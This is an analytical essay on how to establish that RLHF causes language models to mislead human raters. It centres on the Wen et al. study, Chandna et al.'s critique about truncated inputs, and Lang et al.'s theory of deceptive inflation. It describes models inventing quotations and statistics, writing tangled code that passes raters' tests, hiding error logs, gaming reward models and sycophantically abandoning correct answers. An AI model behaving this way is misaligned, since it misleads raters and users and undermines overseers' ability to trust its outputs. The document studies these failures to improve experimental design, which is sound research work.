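# Control conditions needed to attribute misleading outputs to feedback optimization

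## What it takes to say that feedback training caused misleading outputs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using human judgments of its answers as the goal. Developers use it because most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one. But people sometimes approve wrong answers, so a model trained this way can win more approval by becoming more convincing as well as by becoming more correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that this happened on a reading task and a programming task. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) replied that bugs in the training set-up may account for much of the result.

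To settle that dispute about cause, an experimenter has to compare the trained model with a control arm, which is another model that matches it in everything except the suspected cause. The effect to be explained is a rise in misleading outputs, meaning wrong outputs that raters judge to be correct. "Misleading" here doesn't imply that the model intends to mislead.

### The training pipeline

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word or word-fragment across a very large body of text. The resulting base model does not really answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush and then continues with state governors, executive orders and calendar trivia, as a scraped web page might.

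The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model prompts with example answers and the model learns to reproduce those answers piece by piece. The resulting supervised-only model answers in the expected format and has had no preference training of its own.

Preference optimization then trains the model toward outputs that people prefer. In the classic form of RLHF, raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the usual assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) is that the gap between two scores fixes how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

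$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores mean an even split; a gap of 2 means that raters pick the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. An optimizer, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), then has the language model write answers, scores them with the reward model, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective as

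$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, usually the supervised-only one. The KL term measures how far the new model's answers have drifted from the old model's, and a larger $\beta$ means harder optimization and more drift.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as the reference point. Many current training recipes add a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers to problems such as math questions. The reward in that stage does track truth, at least on tasks that a program can check.

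### Correctness, rater approval and training reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three scores for an output. Correctness ($R^*$) is whether the output is right by a trusted standard, such as a full set of program tests or the judgment of experts with unlimited time. Rater approval ($R^{\text{human}}$) is whether a human evaluator, usually short of time, judges it correct. The training reward ($R^{\text{train}}$) is the automatic score that training maximizes, which developers use because they cannot afford to have people judge every answer a model writes during training.

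Correctness, training reward and rater approval can differ for the same answer, as a simple arithmetic problem shows. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, so the total is 5 + 8 + 28 = 41. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a small model partway through training gave a fluent answer that went wrong at the last addition and ended at 31. A larger language model, whose verdicts served as the reward, accepted it with a score of 0.82. Correctness is therefore zero, while the training reward is high. Rater approval depends on whether the rater checks the final addition or only the 8 and the 28.

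The training reward and rater approval can also diverge. Wen and colleagues cite an older summarization model that exploited an automatic metric and produced barely readable text. This is reward hacking, meaning a gain on the training reward without a gain on the goal it stands for, but it misled nobody because any reader could see that the summaries were bad. Misleading outputs require a flaw that the reward and the raters share, so a study that tracks only the training reward can't detect them.

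### The claim as a counterfactual

Saying that feedback caused misleading outputs implies that the outputs would have been less misleading under different feedback. Testing this requires a comparison between a model trained on rater approval and one trained on a different feedback signal. Both arms should use the same starting model, prompts and optimizer, and the same raters should evaluate the final outputs. If raters approve a larger share of the wrong outputs in the approval-trained arm, the feedback signal caused the difference.

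Something close to this has been done for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They started from the supervised-only checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B, a model with a fully public training recipe, and ran DPO on pairs of answers, one from a large Qwen3 model and one from a very small one. The trained model abandoned correct answers 35% of the time when the large model's answers were preferred and 0.6% of the time when the labels were reversed, compared with roughly 12% for the starting checkpoint.

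The contrast is very clean, but it is not quite the one needed to test the claim about human feedback. The labels recorded which model had written an answer and did not reflect any person's approval. Reversing them also trains the model to write like a much weaker one, which changes a good deal besides sycophancy.

The choice of the alternative signal matters, and a little arithmetic shows why. Shapira and colleagues start from the known exact solution of the objective above, which is a reweighting of the starting model:

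$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Suppose a supervised-only model gives correct answers 40% of the time, plainly wrong answers 40% of the time, and wrong but persuasive answers 20% of the time. Raters approve everything except the plainly wrong answers, so they approve a third of the wrong answers. Training then multiplies the weight of every approved answer by four.

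| | Correct | Plainly wrong | Wrong but persuasive | Share of wrong answers that raters approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 40% | 20% | 33% |
| Reward tracks approval | 57% | 14% | 29% | 67% |
| Reward tracks correctness | 73% | 18% | 9% | 33% |

Accuracy rises in both arms, so a gain in accuracy doesn't rule out that a model has also become more misleading. The model already gave persuasive wrong answers before training began, and the approval reward only made them more common. Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this in an idealized setting, where the size of the shift scales with how mixed the starting model's behavior already is, and a behavior that starts at zero probability stays at zero. It can therefore be true of the same model that pretraining produced the habit and that feedback made it worse. Real training only approximates the formula, but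 the point about amplification should still hold.

The full claim bundles together four statements that need different evidence:

1. Raters approve wrong outputs more often after the training than before it.
2. The training stage caused that rise.
3. It did so because the reward tracks approval and not truth.
4. The same thing happens in ordinary practice, and not only in a faulty set-up.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a clear case with language models as raters. Over three training runs against a panel of AI judges, the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41.2% to 73.3%, while accuracy stayed the same. A judge not used in training was also fooled more often. Only a study with people can show whether hurried people would respond the same way.

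The statement about the reward is the hardest to establish. Shapira and colleagues call the existing evidence on sycophancy "mostly observational" and note that it often doesn't show whether the learned reward, the optimization algorithm or some interaction of the two causes the increase. The statement about ordinary practice is independent of the rest, because an experiment with a broken pipeline can demonstrate the first three for that pipeline but give developers with a working pipeline little evidence about their own.

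### Rival explanations

Six other explanations could produce the same headline result. Each of them predicts something different in at least one comparison.

| Rival explanation | Comparison that tests it | Result that would favor the rival |
|---|---|---|
| The habit came from pretraining or from the example answers | Run the same evaluation on the base, supervised-only and final models | The supervised-only model misleads raters about as often as the final one |
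| An honest answer was out of reach | Give the model and the reward enough information to tell right from wrong, then train again | Accuracy rises and the misleading outputs stop increasing |
| Any further training would have done it | Train for as long on a random reward, and separately on a ground-truth reward | Those arms show a similar rise |
| The optimizer is at fault | Keep the reward and change the method, for instance by drawing several answers from the untrained model and keeping the top-scoring one | The rise appears under one optimizer only |
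| Raters or questions differed | Assign the same blinded raters at random to outputs on the same questions | The rise disappears once raters and questions match |
| Chance | Repeat the training from different random seeds, with enough raters and questions | The runs disagree, or the interval around the rise includes zero |

The first rival explanation, that the behavior was already present before preference optimization, has serious support for sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on the public checkpoints of three open models. In all nine pairings of model and test, the supervised-only model scored at least 92% as high as the model after preference optimization. Yet one of the three models was OLMo 3 7B, and Blank and colleagues found that the rate at which it abandons correct answers rose from 12% to 32% at the DPO stage.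 On the most similar test in Yang and colleagues' study, the rate rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. The two teams used different questions and different kinds of pushback, so how much of the behavior is attributed to each stage seems to depend heavily on the test. The supervised-only model is also an imperfect control because, as Yang and colleagues note, much of its example data came from frontier models that had themselves gone through preference training.

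An honest answer may be unattainable because the model lacks the text it needs or because the reward cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In either case, training cannot do much for accuracy and can mainly improve persuasion. A rise in misleading outputs would then be real, and feedback would be part of its cause, but the finding would be about missing information. The remaining question would be whether developers commonly train under such conditions.

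Further training of any kind changes a model, and training on a random signal measures by how much. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) compares models trained on an AI judge's verdicts with models trained on random rejections, matched so that both declined to answer equally often overall. On the kinds of question where the judge accepted the fewest right answers, the judge-trained models withheld more answers that they knew, by 7 percentage points at one setting (interval 2 to 11) and 11 at another (4 to 18). Without the random control, every extra refusal would have been attributed to the judge, instead of only this difference.

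If misleading behavior also grows when the reward depends on verified correctness, then rewarding approval cannot be the only cause. In OLMo 3, Yang and colleagues found that the largest single rise in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came in the stage with verifiable rewards, after preference optimization had finished. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) likewise attributes confident wrong answers to reward optimization in general, with checkable rewards as well as with preferences. These findings are only suggestive, because consecutive stages differ in their prompts and data as well as in their reward.

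Blank and colleagues tried six alternatives to DPO that also learn from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. All six produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, so the effect is not peculiar to DPO. Supervised training on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, which suggests that the contrast contributes more to the increase than the content of the preferred answers does.

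Even when both models answer the same questions, they can get different ones wrong, which can distort a comparison of how often raters approve their wrong answers. Suppose a model starts with 60 blatant errors, of which raters approve 10%, and 40 subtle ones, of which they approve 60%. Raters approve 30 of the 100 wrong answers. Training then corrects 50 of the blatant errors and changes nothing else. Raters now approve 25 of the remaining 50, so the approval rate has risen from 30% to 50% although none of the remaining errors has become more convincing. Comparing the models only on questions that both get wrong removes most of this artifact.

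Chance affects training runs as well as ratings. Two runs with the same settings can produce different models because of the order of the data and the random sampling of answers. Using many raters gives a precise estimate for the model they rated, but it doesn't show how a second run would have turned out.

### The limits of a before-and-after comparison

In the simplest design, raters see outputs from the supervised-only model and the RLHF model without being told which is which. Wen and colleagues used this design for their main study and also ran a smaller experiment with a correctness reward. If done carefully, this design can establish that raters approve more of the wrong outputs after training.

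The before-and-after comparison also gives some evidence that the training stage was responsible. Both models share the same pretraining and the same example answers, so these cannot explain the difference on their own. But besides receiving feedback about quality, the later model has gone through many more updates on new prompts, its answers may have changed in length and format, and it comes from a single run that might have gone differently. The before-and-after figures measure the combined effect of all these factors.

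The design cannot show what role the reward played in the rise, because it includes only one reward. Reinforcing answers chosen by coin toss could have produced the same rise, and a reader could not tell from the two figures. The design also cannot show that the result holds in ordinary practice, because any fault in the set-up affects all of the training that the comparison measures. More raters and more questions would make the estimate of the rise more precise but would not help identify its cause.

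## The main disputed study and its re-examination

The dispute between Wen and colleagues and Chandna and colleagues concerns a possible fault of this kind. Both teams accept that training on approval can give a model an incentive to mislead. They disagree about whether the experiment shows this happening under ordinary training, or only when the model and its reward lacked the text needed to get the answer right.

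### Tasks and models

Wen and colleagues wanted tasks with trusted answers on which a hurried person could easily miss an error. For reading, they used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct answer to each question. Wen and colleagues cut the four choices to two, keeping the correct one and the wrong one that had drawn the most votes, so a model that guesses is right about half the time. The model has to name a choice and write an argument for it, but only the choice counts toward correctness.

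The study's programming tasks came from APPS, a collection of algorithm problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test.

Both starting models are small, with about 7 billion parameters each. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 on 531 example answers with arguments. For programming, they fine-tuned Deepseek-Coder on 2,148 problems with reference solutions. They then ran PPO on 8,525 reading questions and 2,165 programming problems.

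### Three training rewards

The reading task had two rewards, each used to train a separate model. The task-specific reward model learned from verdicts collected in an earlier study of AI debate, where people judged answers paired with arguments and had no time limit. The general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons made on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users type a prompt, read answers from two models and pick the better one.

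For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule that imitates a rater. In a pilot study, their raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests to check each program. The rule therefore gives a program full reward if it passes the two easiest tests for its problem, meaning the two that the starting model's own programs pass most often. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with those of real raters, compared with 0.63 between two raters and 0.49 between true correctness and raters' verdicts.

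The rule is a fair stand-in for a rater, but the programming experiment used no learned reward model and no human feedback during training. It tests what happens when a model optimizes against a checker about as thorough as a hurried person.

### Raters and approval

Wen and colleagues hired 35 raters through the freelancing site Upwork for the reading task, many of them teachers, writers or editors. For the programming task, they hired 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. They had started with 45 and 20 people respectively, and dropped those who did badly or carelessly in a practice round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued.

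Raters on the reading task had three minutes with the question, the two choices, the passage and the model's output. Raters on the programming task had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. The interface disabled copying, so raters could not paste the code into a chatbot. The researchers assigned questions at random, never gave a rater the same question twice, and hid the source of each output. Each dataset supplied 250 questions.

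Raters chose one of five levels of confidence that the output was correct, from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. A rater who was unsure therefore did not approve, so part of any rise in approval may come from raters who moved from "unsure" to "probably right".

Approval rose by 9.4 percentage points on the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward, by 6.0 points on the same task with the task-specific reward, and by 14.3 points on programming. Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments; by Chandna and colleagues' reading, accuracy with the Chatbot Arena reward went from about 52% to about 50%. Raters also made more mistakes when judging the RLHF models' outputs, and in particular approved more of the wrong ones.

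The raters' written comments suggest how this happened. Both reading models invented evidence, but the supervised-only model's inventions were often irrelevant to its answer. It also sometimes switched from defending one choice to defending the other, while the RLHF model stuck to its choice. On a question about open-access journals, the RLHF model supported a wrong answer with economic statistics that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated, and the rater commented that the statistics indicated the answer was correct.

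In programming, the RLHF model's wrong programs used fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters gave up reading them and relied on tests. In one case, the RLHF model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full APPS set. The supervised-only model's program for the same problem failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

### Unintended and intended sophistry

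Other researchers had already built models that mislead. Wen and colleagues made the new claim that the behavior had appeared without anyone trying to produce it. They call this unintended sophistry (U-Sophistry) and contrast it with intended sophistry (I-Sophistry), in which researchers induce the behavior and hope their findings will carry over to natural cases.

Wen and colleagues count a model's bad behavior as "unintended" only if the reward, the fine-tuning data and the prompts are all innocuous, meaning that none of them deliberately steers the model toward it. Earlier work did not meet all three conditions. One team had told its model in the prompt to deceive people, another had fine-tuned a model to write vulnerable code whenever a trigger appeared, and a third had used rewards designed for exploitation. Wen and colleagues say that their own models came from "standard, innocuous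 practices".

The distinction matters in practice because researchers have tested detectors of misleading behavior mostly on the intended kind. One detector, which reads a model's internal activations, had identified the flawed programs of the model with the trigger with a score of 99.3%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Wen and colleagues trained an improved version and found that it did little better than guessing on their own RLHF model. They concluded that detectors which work on artificially induced deception may fail on the natural kind. That conclusion depends on their model being a natural case, which Chandna and colleagues dispute.

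### The missing story

Chandna and colleagues set out to extend the study to feedback from AI systems, not to critique it. They began by rerunning the published code on the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward, and reproduced the main pattern, in which the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They posted their findings in December 2025, and ICLR, the machine-learning conference that had published the original study earlier that year, included them in its 2026 blog track.

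They became suspicious because, after PPO, their models gave the same letter for about 98% of questions, "A" in some runs and "B" in others. They then tested the supervised-only model that Wen and colleagues had released and found that it already answered "B" 88.5% of the time. The original team had not known about this.

A model that always gives the same letter is right as often as that letter is correct, whatever the passage contains. With two choices in balanced order, that is half the time. Training can still improve the argument that follows the letter, but it can't change the model's accuracy as long as the letter stays the same.

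The models in the original human study may not have collapsed so completely. Wen and colleagues printed examples of RLHF answers with both letters, though these may come from the two different reward experiments. Such a collapse would make the accuracy figures nearly meaningless, but it would weaken the comparison of persuasiveness less. When the supervised-only model and the RLHF model gave the same letter, raters were comparing two arguments for the same answer, so any difference in approval must come from the argument.

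The cause seemed to be the code that prepared the inputs, which cut each story off after about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of an average passage. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096 tokens, but that is about 8.5 times the limit in the code.

To see how much this mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full story, the shortened story, the question and the two answers, and asked whether the shortened story still settled which answer was right. In 86% to 88% of cases it did not. GPT-4o is a reasonable judge of this, since it picked the right answer from the full story more than 90% of the time. However, the standard was strict, because the remaining text had to settle the answer "unambiguously", and a fragment that only hints at the answer would still help a model choose between the two.

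These figures imply a low ceiling on accuracy. If the model answered perfectly whenever the fragment settled the question, in about 12% of cases, and guessed in the other 88%, it would be right $0.12 + 0.88 \times 0.5 = 56\%$ of the time. Its starting accuracy was already about 52%. Hints in the fragments could raise the ceiling somewhat, and Wen and colleagues did report higher accuracy when they trained on correctness itself, so there was some room for improvement. But that room was small, which weakens the finding that correctness barely increased.

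The reward model had even less information. In both reading experiments, its input was the question, the two choices, and the model's answer and argument, with none of the story. It could not check a quotation or look for the relevant scene, but it could score how much an argument resembled the arguments that people had liked.

The RLHF model's habits look much less surprising under these conditions. The model had only the first tenth of a story and had to argue for an answer about the rest. It could hardly quote the decisive passage, so it had to invent one, and the reward model could not distinguish an invented passage from a real one. The model also had to pick a letter, although raters could choose "I'm not sure", so it could not give the honest response that the excerpt doesn't settle the question.

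### The rerun with the full story

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model. This required a longer context, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can take in 128,000 tokens. They had the model write out its reasoning before naming a choice, whereas the original had named a choice first and then defended it. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt to follow the earlier debate study more closely. The new prompt included a scheme that marks each quotation as verified or unverified, depending on whether it matches the story word for word.

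On this version of the task, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the training reward rose too. The model's answers became fairly evenly divided between the letters.

A separate set of training curves shows accuracy climbing from 36% to 70%, but some of that improvement came from the model learning to finish its answers. Guessing between two choices should score 50%, and at least some of the low readings early in training came from answers that ran out of space before the model had named a choice. The 20 or so points above chance at the end are better evidence that the model had learned to use the story. The starting accuracy of 49% is also odd for a model that had the whole text. Chandna and colleagues attribute this mostly to limited supervised fine-tuning.

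Even so, the rerun shows that PPO against a reward model trained on general human preferences can improve accuracy on this task. When both the model and the reward model had access to the story, broadly the same method trained the model to answer correctly much more often.

### The ablation

Because the rerun had changed several things at once, Chandna and colleagues ran one more experiment to isolate the effect of the story. They kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts but cut the stories short again and withheld them from the reward model. The results form a two-by-two comparison with one empty cell.

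| | Story cut short, and withheld from the reward model | Full story for both |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, answer before argument | Reward rises, accuracy slips | Not run |
| Llama 3.1, reasoning before answer | Accuracy stays near chance, no reward hacking | Accuracy rises from 49% to 72% |

The bottom row supports the critique well. With the same model and prompts, restoring the story raised the result from almost no learning to a large gain.

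The left-hand column supports it less well. Chandna and colleagues write that the reward hacking in the original set-up was "entirely due" to the missing text. But the text was missing in both cells of that column and the hacking appeared in only one, so missing text was evidently not enough to produce it. Something else that changed between the two set-ups must have contributed, perhaps the older model or the habit of answering before arguing. Chandna and colleagues did not test these differences separately.

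They answer that the original result is fragile either way. If the newer model made the hacking disappear, the result may not hold across models; if the prompts did, it may not hold in even slightly more realistic settings. This is a fair argument against generalizing from the original study, and it has stronger evidence than the separate claim that the missing text explains the result.

Testing the untested combination could settle part of this. Llama 2 cannot process a 5,000-token story, but an experimenter could use only the shorter stories or raise the limit from 482 tokens to about 3,500. Running Llama 3.1 with the original answer-first prompt would fill in another part.

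For this comparison, Chandna and colleagues also use a definition of reward hacking that doesn't match the original claim. They require training reward to rise while correctness falls, but Wen and colleagues claimed that rater approval rises while correctness stays about the same. In the ablation, accuracy stayed close to chance. If the training reward rose at the same time, the run shows much the same pattern as the original study's main result, and it would be wrong to conclude that the model had not become more misleading.

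These experiments don't show whether the trained models mislead people, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They argue that fooling the reward model is an important precondition for fooling people, so a model that stops hacking its reward is unlikely to be misleading anyone. That is plausible when hacking means persuasion in general, but wrong answers can become more convincing without accuracy falling, as the earlier worked example of approval training showed. The model that reached 72% accuracy had been trained under instructions to focus on "clarity and persuasiveness". Nobody has tested whether hurried raters find the 28% of its answers that are wrong more convincing than the wrong answers from before training.

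The rerun also covered only one of the three experiments. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and the team had an academic budget. The team expects the task-specific reward to have the same problem, which seems right because that reward model never received the story, even during training. The argument applies less easily to programming.

### The weaker case against the programming result

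The code also truncated the programming inputs, allowing 384 tokens for the problem description and 384 for the program. Chandna and colleagues put the share of problems that lost part of their text at about 35% in one place and roughly 30% in another. Some reference solutions also exceed the output limit, so for some problems a correct program may not have fitted.

Chandna and colleagues suggest that the tight output limit may have pushed the model toward dense code, since a program that runs over the limit is cut off and probably loses its reward. Dense code is harder for a rater to follow, and it would fit the finding that the RLHF model wrote fewer helper functions. They also suggest that a model given only part of the problem might write more complicated programs to cover the missing cases. Both suggestions are reasonable, but no experiment has tested either. The critics themselves said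 they would be somewhat surprised if truncation accounted for most of the programming effect.

Their caution seems justified. Around two thirds of the problems reached the model intact, and the supervised-only model solved about 35% of the test problems in their own check, so the model could often have written a correct program. The reward came from running the program, so it reflected at least part of what makes a program correct. If missing information were the whole explanation, the effect should be smallest here, where the least information was missing, but approval rose more than in either reading experiment.

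The programming experiment has a different weakness in its reward. A program that passes the two easiest tests earns full reward, and passing the other 32 or so earns nothing extra. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because it resembles what raters do, and their correlations support the resemblance. But the rule is also a known flaw that they built in by hand, and the model learned to exploit the same type of flaw in the raters. It is debatable whether such a reward is innocuous, since a developer with 34 tests would normally use all of them.

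### Disclosure and the original team's reply

Chandna and colleagues also complain that the missing inputs are "not actually mentioned anywhere in the paper". This is only partly correct, because an appendix table in Wen and colleagues' paper lists the training data for each stage. The table lists the question, the answer options, and the answer with its argument for the task-specific reward model, and the question and the answer options for PPO. It doesn't list the passage for either.

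An attentive reader could therefore have discovered from the table that the reward model worked without the story. But the table is a weak disclosure. The main text introduces the task as one with a long passage and does not say that the passage was absent from training. The table also doesn't match the code, in which the language model did receive the opening of each story, and it omits the 482-token limit and the fact that most of the questions had become unanswerable. The charge holds for the shortened stories but is too strong for the reward model's input.

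The original team replied to the critique that the flaws in the reward were deliberate and meant to simulate flawed supervision. They had not prompted the model to deceive, fine-tuned it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. In their view, a flawed reward alone does not make the resulting misbehavior intended, since every reward model that learns from human preferences has flaws. They granted that intention is a matter of degree and that people may draw the line elsewhere.

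They gave two reasons why their setup was realistic. First, shortening inputs is common in popular reinforcement-learning software, including the library they used, and many companies cannot afford to train on long texts, although the largest laboratories can. Second, real raters with limited time cannot check a long source for every answer, so a reward model without the source is a fair imitation of them. They noted that earlier work on AI debate had also withheld the passage from its judges.

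Chandna and colleagues answer that the judges in the debate work could read two opposing arguments or question the model, and had a tool that showed which quotations were genuine. A judge who has one argument and no way to check it can only judge it by how it sounds. Chandna and colleagues add that a company preparing training data would treat both problems as serious bugs, because it would want to make sure the model could learn the right answer.

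The reply is more convincing about the reward than about the language model. Real raters do miss things, and a study of misleading outputs needs a reward that misses some errors. But Wen and colleagues' raters had the passage on the screen, and although three minutes is too short to read 5,000 tokens, it is long enough to search for a name or look up a quotation. The reward model could do neither, so it could check less than the raters it stood in for. Nor does the raters' lack of time justify cutting nine tenths of the story from the language model's input, since an employee who summarizes a long report for a busy manager is still expected to have read it.

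In the reply, the original team also describes their experiment as a "model organism", meaning a model built to exhibit a fault so that others can study it. The paper had presented its models as the natural case, unlike the artificial models in earlier work. A model organism can show that a mechanism works, but not how common it is in ordinary training.

### Why missing information rewards appearances

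A theoretical account of this mechanism appeared several months before the experiment. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked what RLHF produces when raters observe only part of what the model did. In one of their examples, an assistant installs software while the rater reads a log. The assistant can discard any error messages by adding a short instruction to a command. If the installation then fails, the log is blank at that point.

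A rater who finds no error message has to guess whether the assistant never attempted the installation or tried, failed and hid the error. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, the blank log looks better than an error message, and the feedback teaches the assistant to hide its errors. In a small simulation, the assistant switched from hiding errors to installing normally at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

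The general version needs only a few definitions. Let $s$ be everything that happened and $G(s)$ its true value. The rater observes only $O(s)$, holds a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$ about what may have happened, and judges by the expected value under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Standard RLHF assumes that the rater's choices reflect $G$. Lang and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, it instead learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, apart from a constant that makes no difference. Training therefore maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, rather than $J$, the average true value. A model that maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$ produces whatever makes the rater believe that something good happened.

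The gap between appearance and reality has two parts. The overestimation error is $\max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$, the amount by which an outcome looks better than it is. The underestimation error is $\max(0,\, G - G_{\text{obs}})$, the amount by which it looks worse. If $\overline{E}^+$ and $\overline{E}^-$ are the averages of these errors over everything a model $\pi$ does, then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \overline{E}^+(\pi) - \overline{E}^-(\pi)$$

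A model that is best by appearances has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than one that is truly best, provided neither is best by both standards. Both sides of the equation are therefore larger for the first model, which requires higher overestimation or lower underestimation. Lang and colleagues call higher overestimation combined with better appearances "deceptive inflation". They use "overjustification" for lower underestimation achieved by sacrificing true value, as when an assistant fills the log with unwanted detail to prove that it did the work. They prove that at least one of the two must occur. The theorem also covers direct methods such as DPO.

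Made-up numbers can show how the reading task fits this framework. Suppose the reward model has no access to the story and has learned that answers with plain arguments are right 50% of the time and answers with quotations 70% of the time, so it scores them 0.5 and 0.7. The language model has too little of the story to do better than guess, but it can produce either kind of answer.

| Style of argument | Accuracy | Average score | Average overestimation | Average underestimation |
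|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| With invented quotations | 50% | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Adding quotations raises the score by 0.2 and leaves accuracy where it was. That is deceptive inflation.

In the same example, suppose only the language model has the story and could answer correctly 90% of the time. Its arguments with quotations still score 0.7 whether they are right or wrong, so the reward doesn't favor the right ones. If only the reward model has the story, it can give lower scores to invented quotations and wrong choices, but the language model is still guessing, and half its answers will be wrong however it writes them.

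The problem arises because the reward model still treats quotations as a sign of a correct answer, although they stopped being one when the language model began to invent them. Lang and colleagues point out that a perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the current model behaves would not be fooled on average, though they consider that case unrealistic. A reward model that developers fit once and then freeze is very different from such a rater.

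Lang and colleagues tried to correct for the missing information by telling the learning algorithm what the rater could and couldn't observe. They tested this in four small simulated cases and reached the best behavior in three, while ordinary RLHF failed in all four. In the remaining case, the rater's choices were compatible with several different goals, and more feedback would not have distinguished between them. The correction also requires detailed knowledge of the rater's beliefs, which nobody has in practice.

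The theory supports only part of what Wen and colleagues claimed. Lang and colleagues assume that the model being trained observes everything and that only the rater's view is limited. In the reading experiment, the language model was also missing most of the story, a case the theory does not cover. The theorem also compares two ideal end points, the model that looks best and the model that is best. It does not imply that a model will mislead more after RLHF than before, which is what the experiment measured. In a later version of their paper, Lang and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues as evidence of deceptive behavior from feedback based on partial observations or limited time. On Chandna and colleagues' account, that description fits the experiment better than the original label of standard practice.

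### Honest success must be possible

An experiment can rule out missing information as the explanation only if the language model can reach an honest, correct answer from the input it receives, and such an answer is rewarded at least some of the time.

Recognition doesn't have to be perfect. If the reward always matched the truth there would be nothing to exploit, and the experiment could not test the hypothesis. What matters is that correctness earns something in its own right. Among answers that are equally fluent and equally confident, the right ones should score higher on average than the wrong ones:

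$$\mathbb{E}[\,r \mid \text{correct, style}\,] \;>\; \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid \text{wrong, style}\,]$$

If a model still becomes more misleading under such a reward, then persuasion won out over an honest alternative that also paid.

An experimenter can check both requirements before training begins. They can test reach by having people or a strong model try to answer from the exact text the language model will receive, after any shortening. They can test recognition by giving the reward model pairs of right and wrong answers written in the same style, with the exact input it will have during training, and counting how often it prefers the right one. Either check would have exposed the problem in the reading task within a day or so, with far less work than 150 hours of human evaluation.

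The reading experiments fail both parts of this standard because, in most cases, the language model could not work out the answer and the reward model could not have confirmed it. The programming experiment does better. Most of its problems were complete and many were solvable. The reward could distinguish a program that fails easy tests from one that passes them, but not a nearly correct program from a fully correct one. This experiment is the stronger evidence, but nobody has yet rerun it with the full problem text and a longer output limit.

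The reading results are still relevant to models that have to answer without the information they need. Companies deploy systems on documents too long to process in full, and people judge answers about documents they haven't read. The experiment suggests that when both happen together, training on approval will make guesses sound better supported than they are. A fairer test would let the model say that it cannot tell, and would reward that response more than a wrong answer with an invented quotation.

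## Measuring correctness and rater approval separately

Even with complete inputs and a reward that credits right answers, experimenters can misread their results if they report only how often raters approve a model's outputs. Approval can rise because the model gets more answers right, because raters accept more of its right answers, or because they accept more of its wrong ones. Only the last means that wrong answers have become more misleading. To tell these causes apart, experimenters need a trusted verdict on whether each output is correct, and a judgment from a rater who has not seen that verdict.

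### How approval breaks down

Let $p$ be the share of outputs that are correct. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that raters approve, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that they approve. Overall approval is the weighted average of the two:

$$\text{approval} = p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}$$

A change in approval then splits exactly into three parts, where a bar marks the average of the values before and after training:

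$$\Delta\text{approval} = \Delta p\,(\overline{\text{TPR}} - \overline{\text{FPR}}) \;+\; \bar{p}\,\Delta\text{TPR} \;+\; (1-\bar{p})\,\Delta\text{FPR}$$

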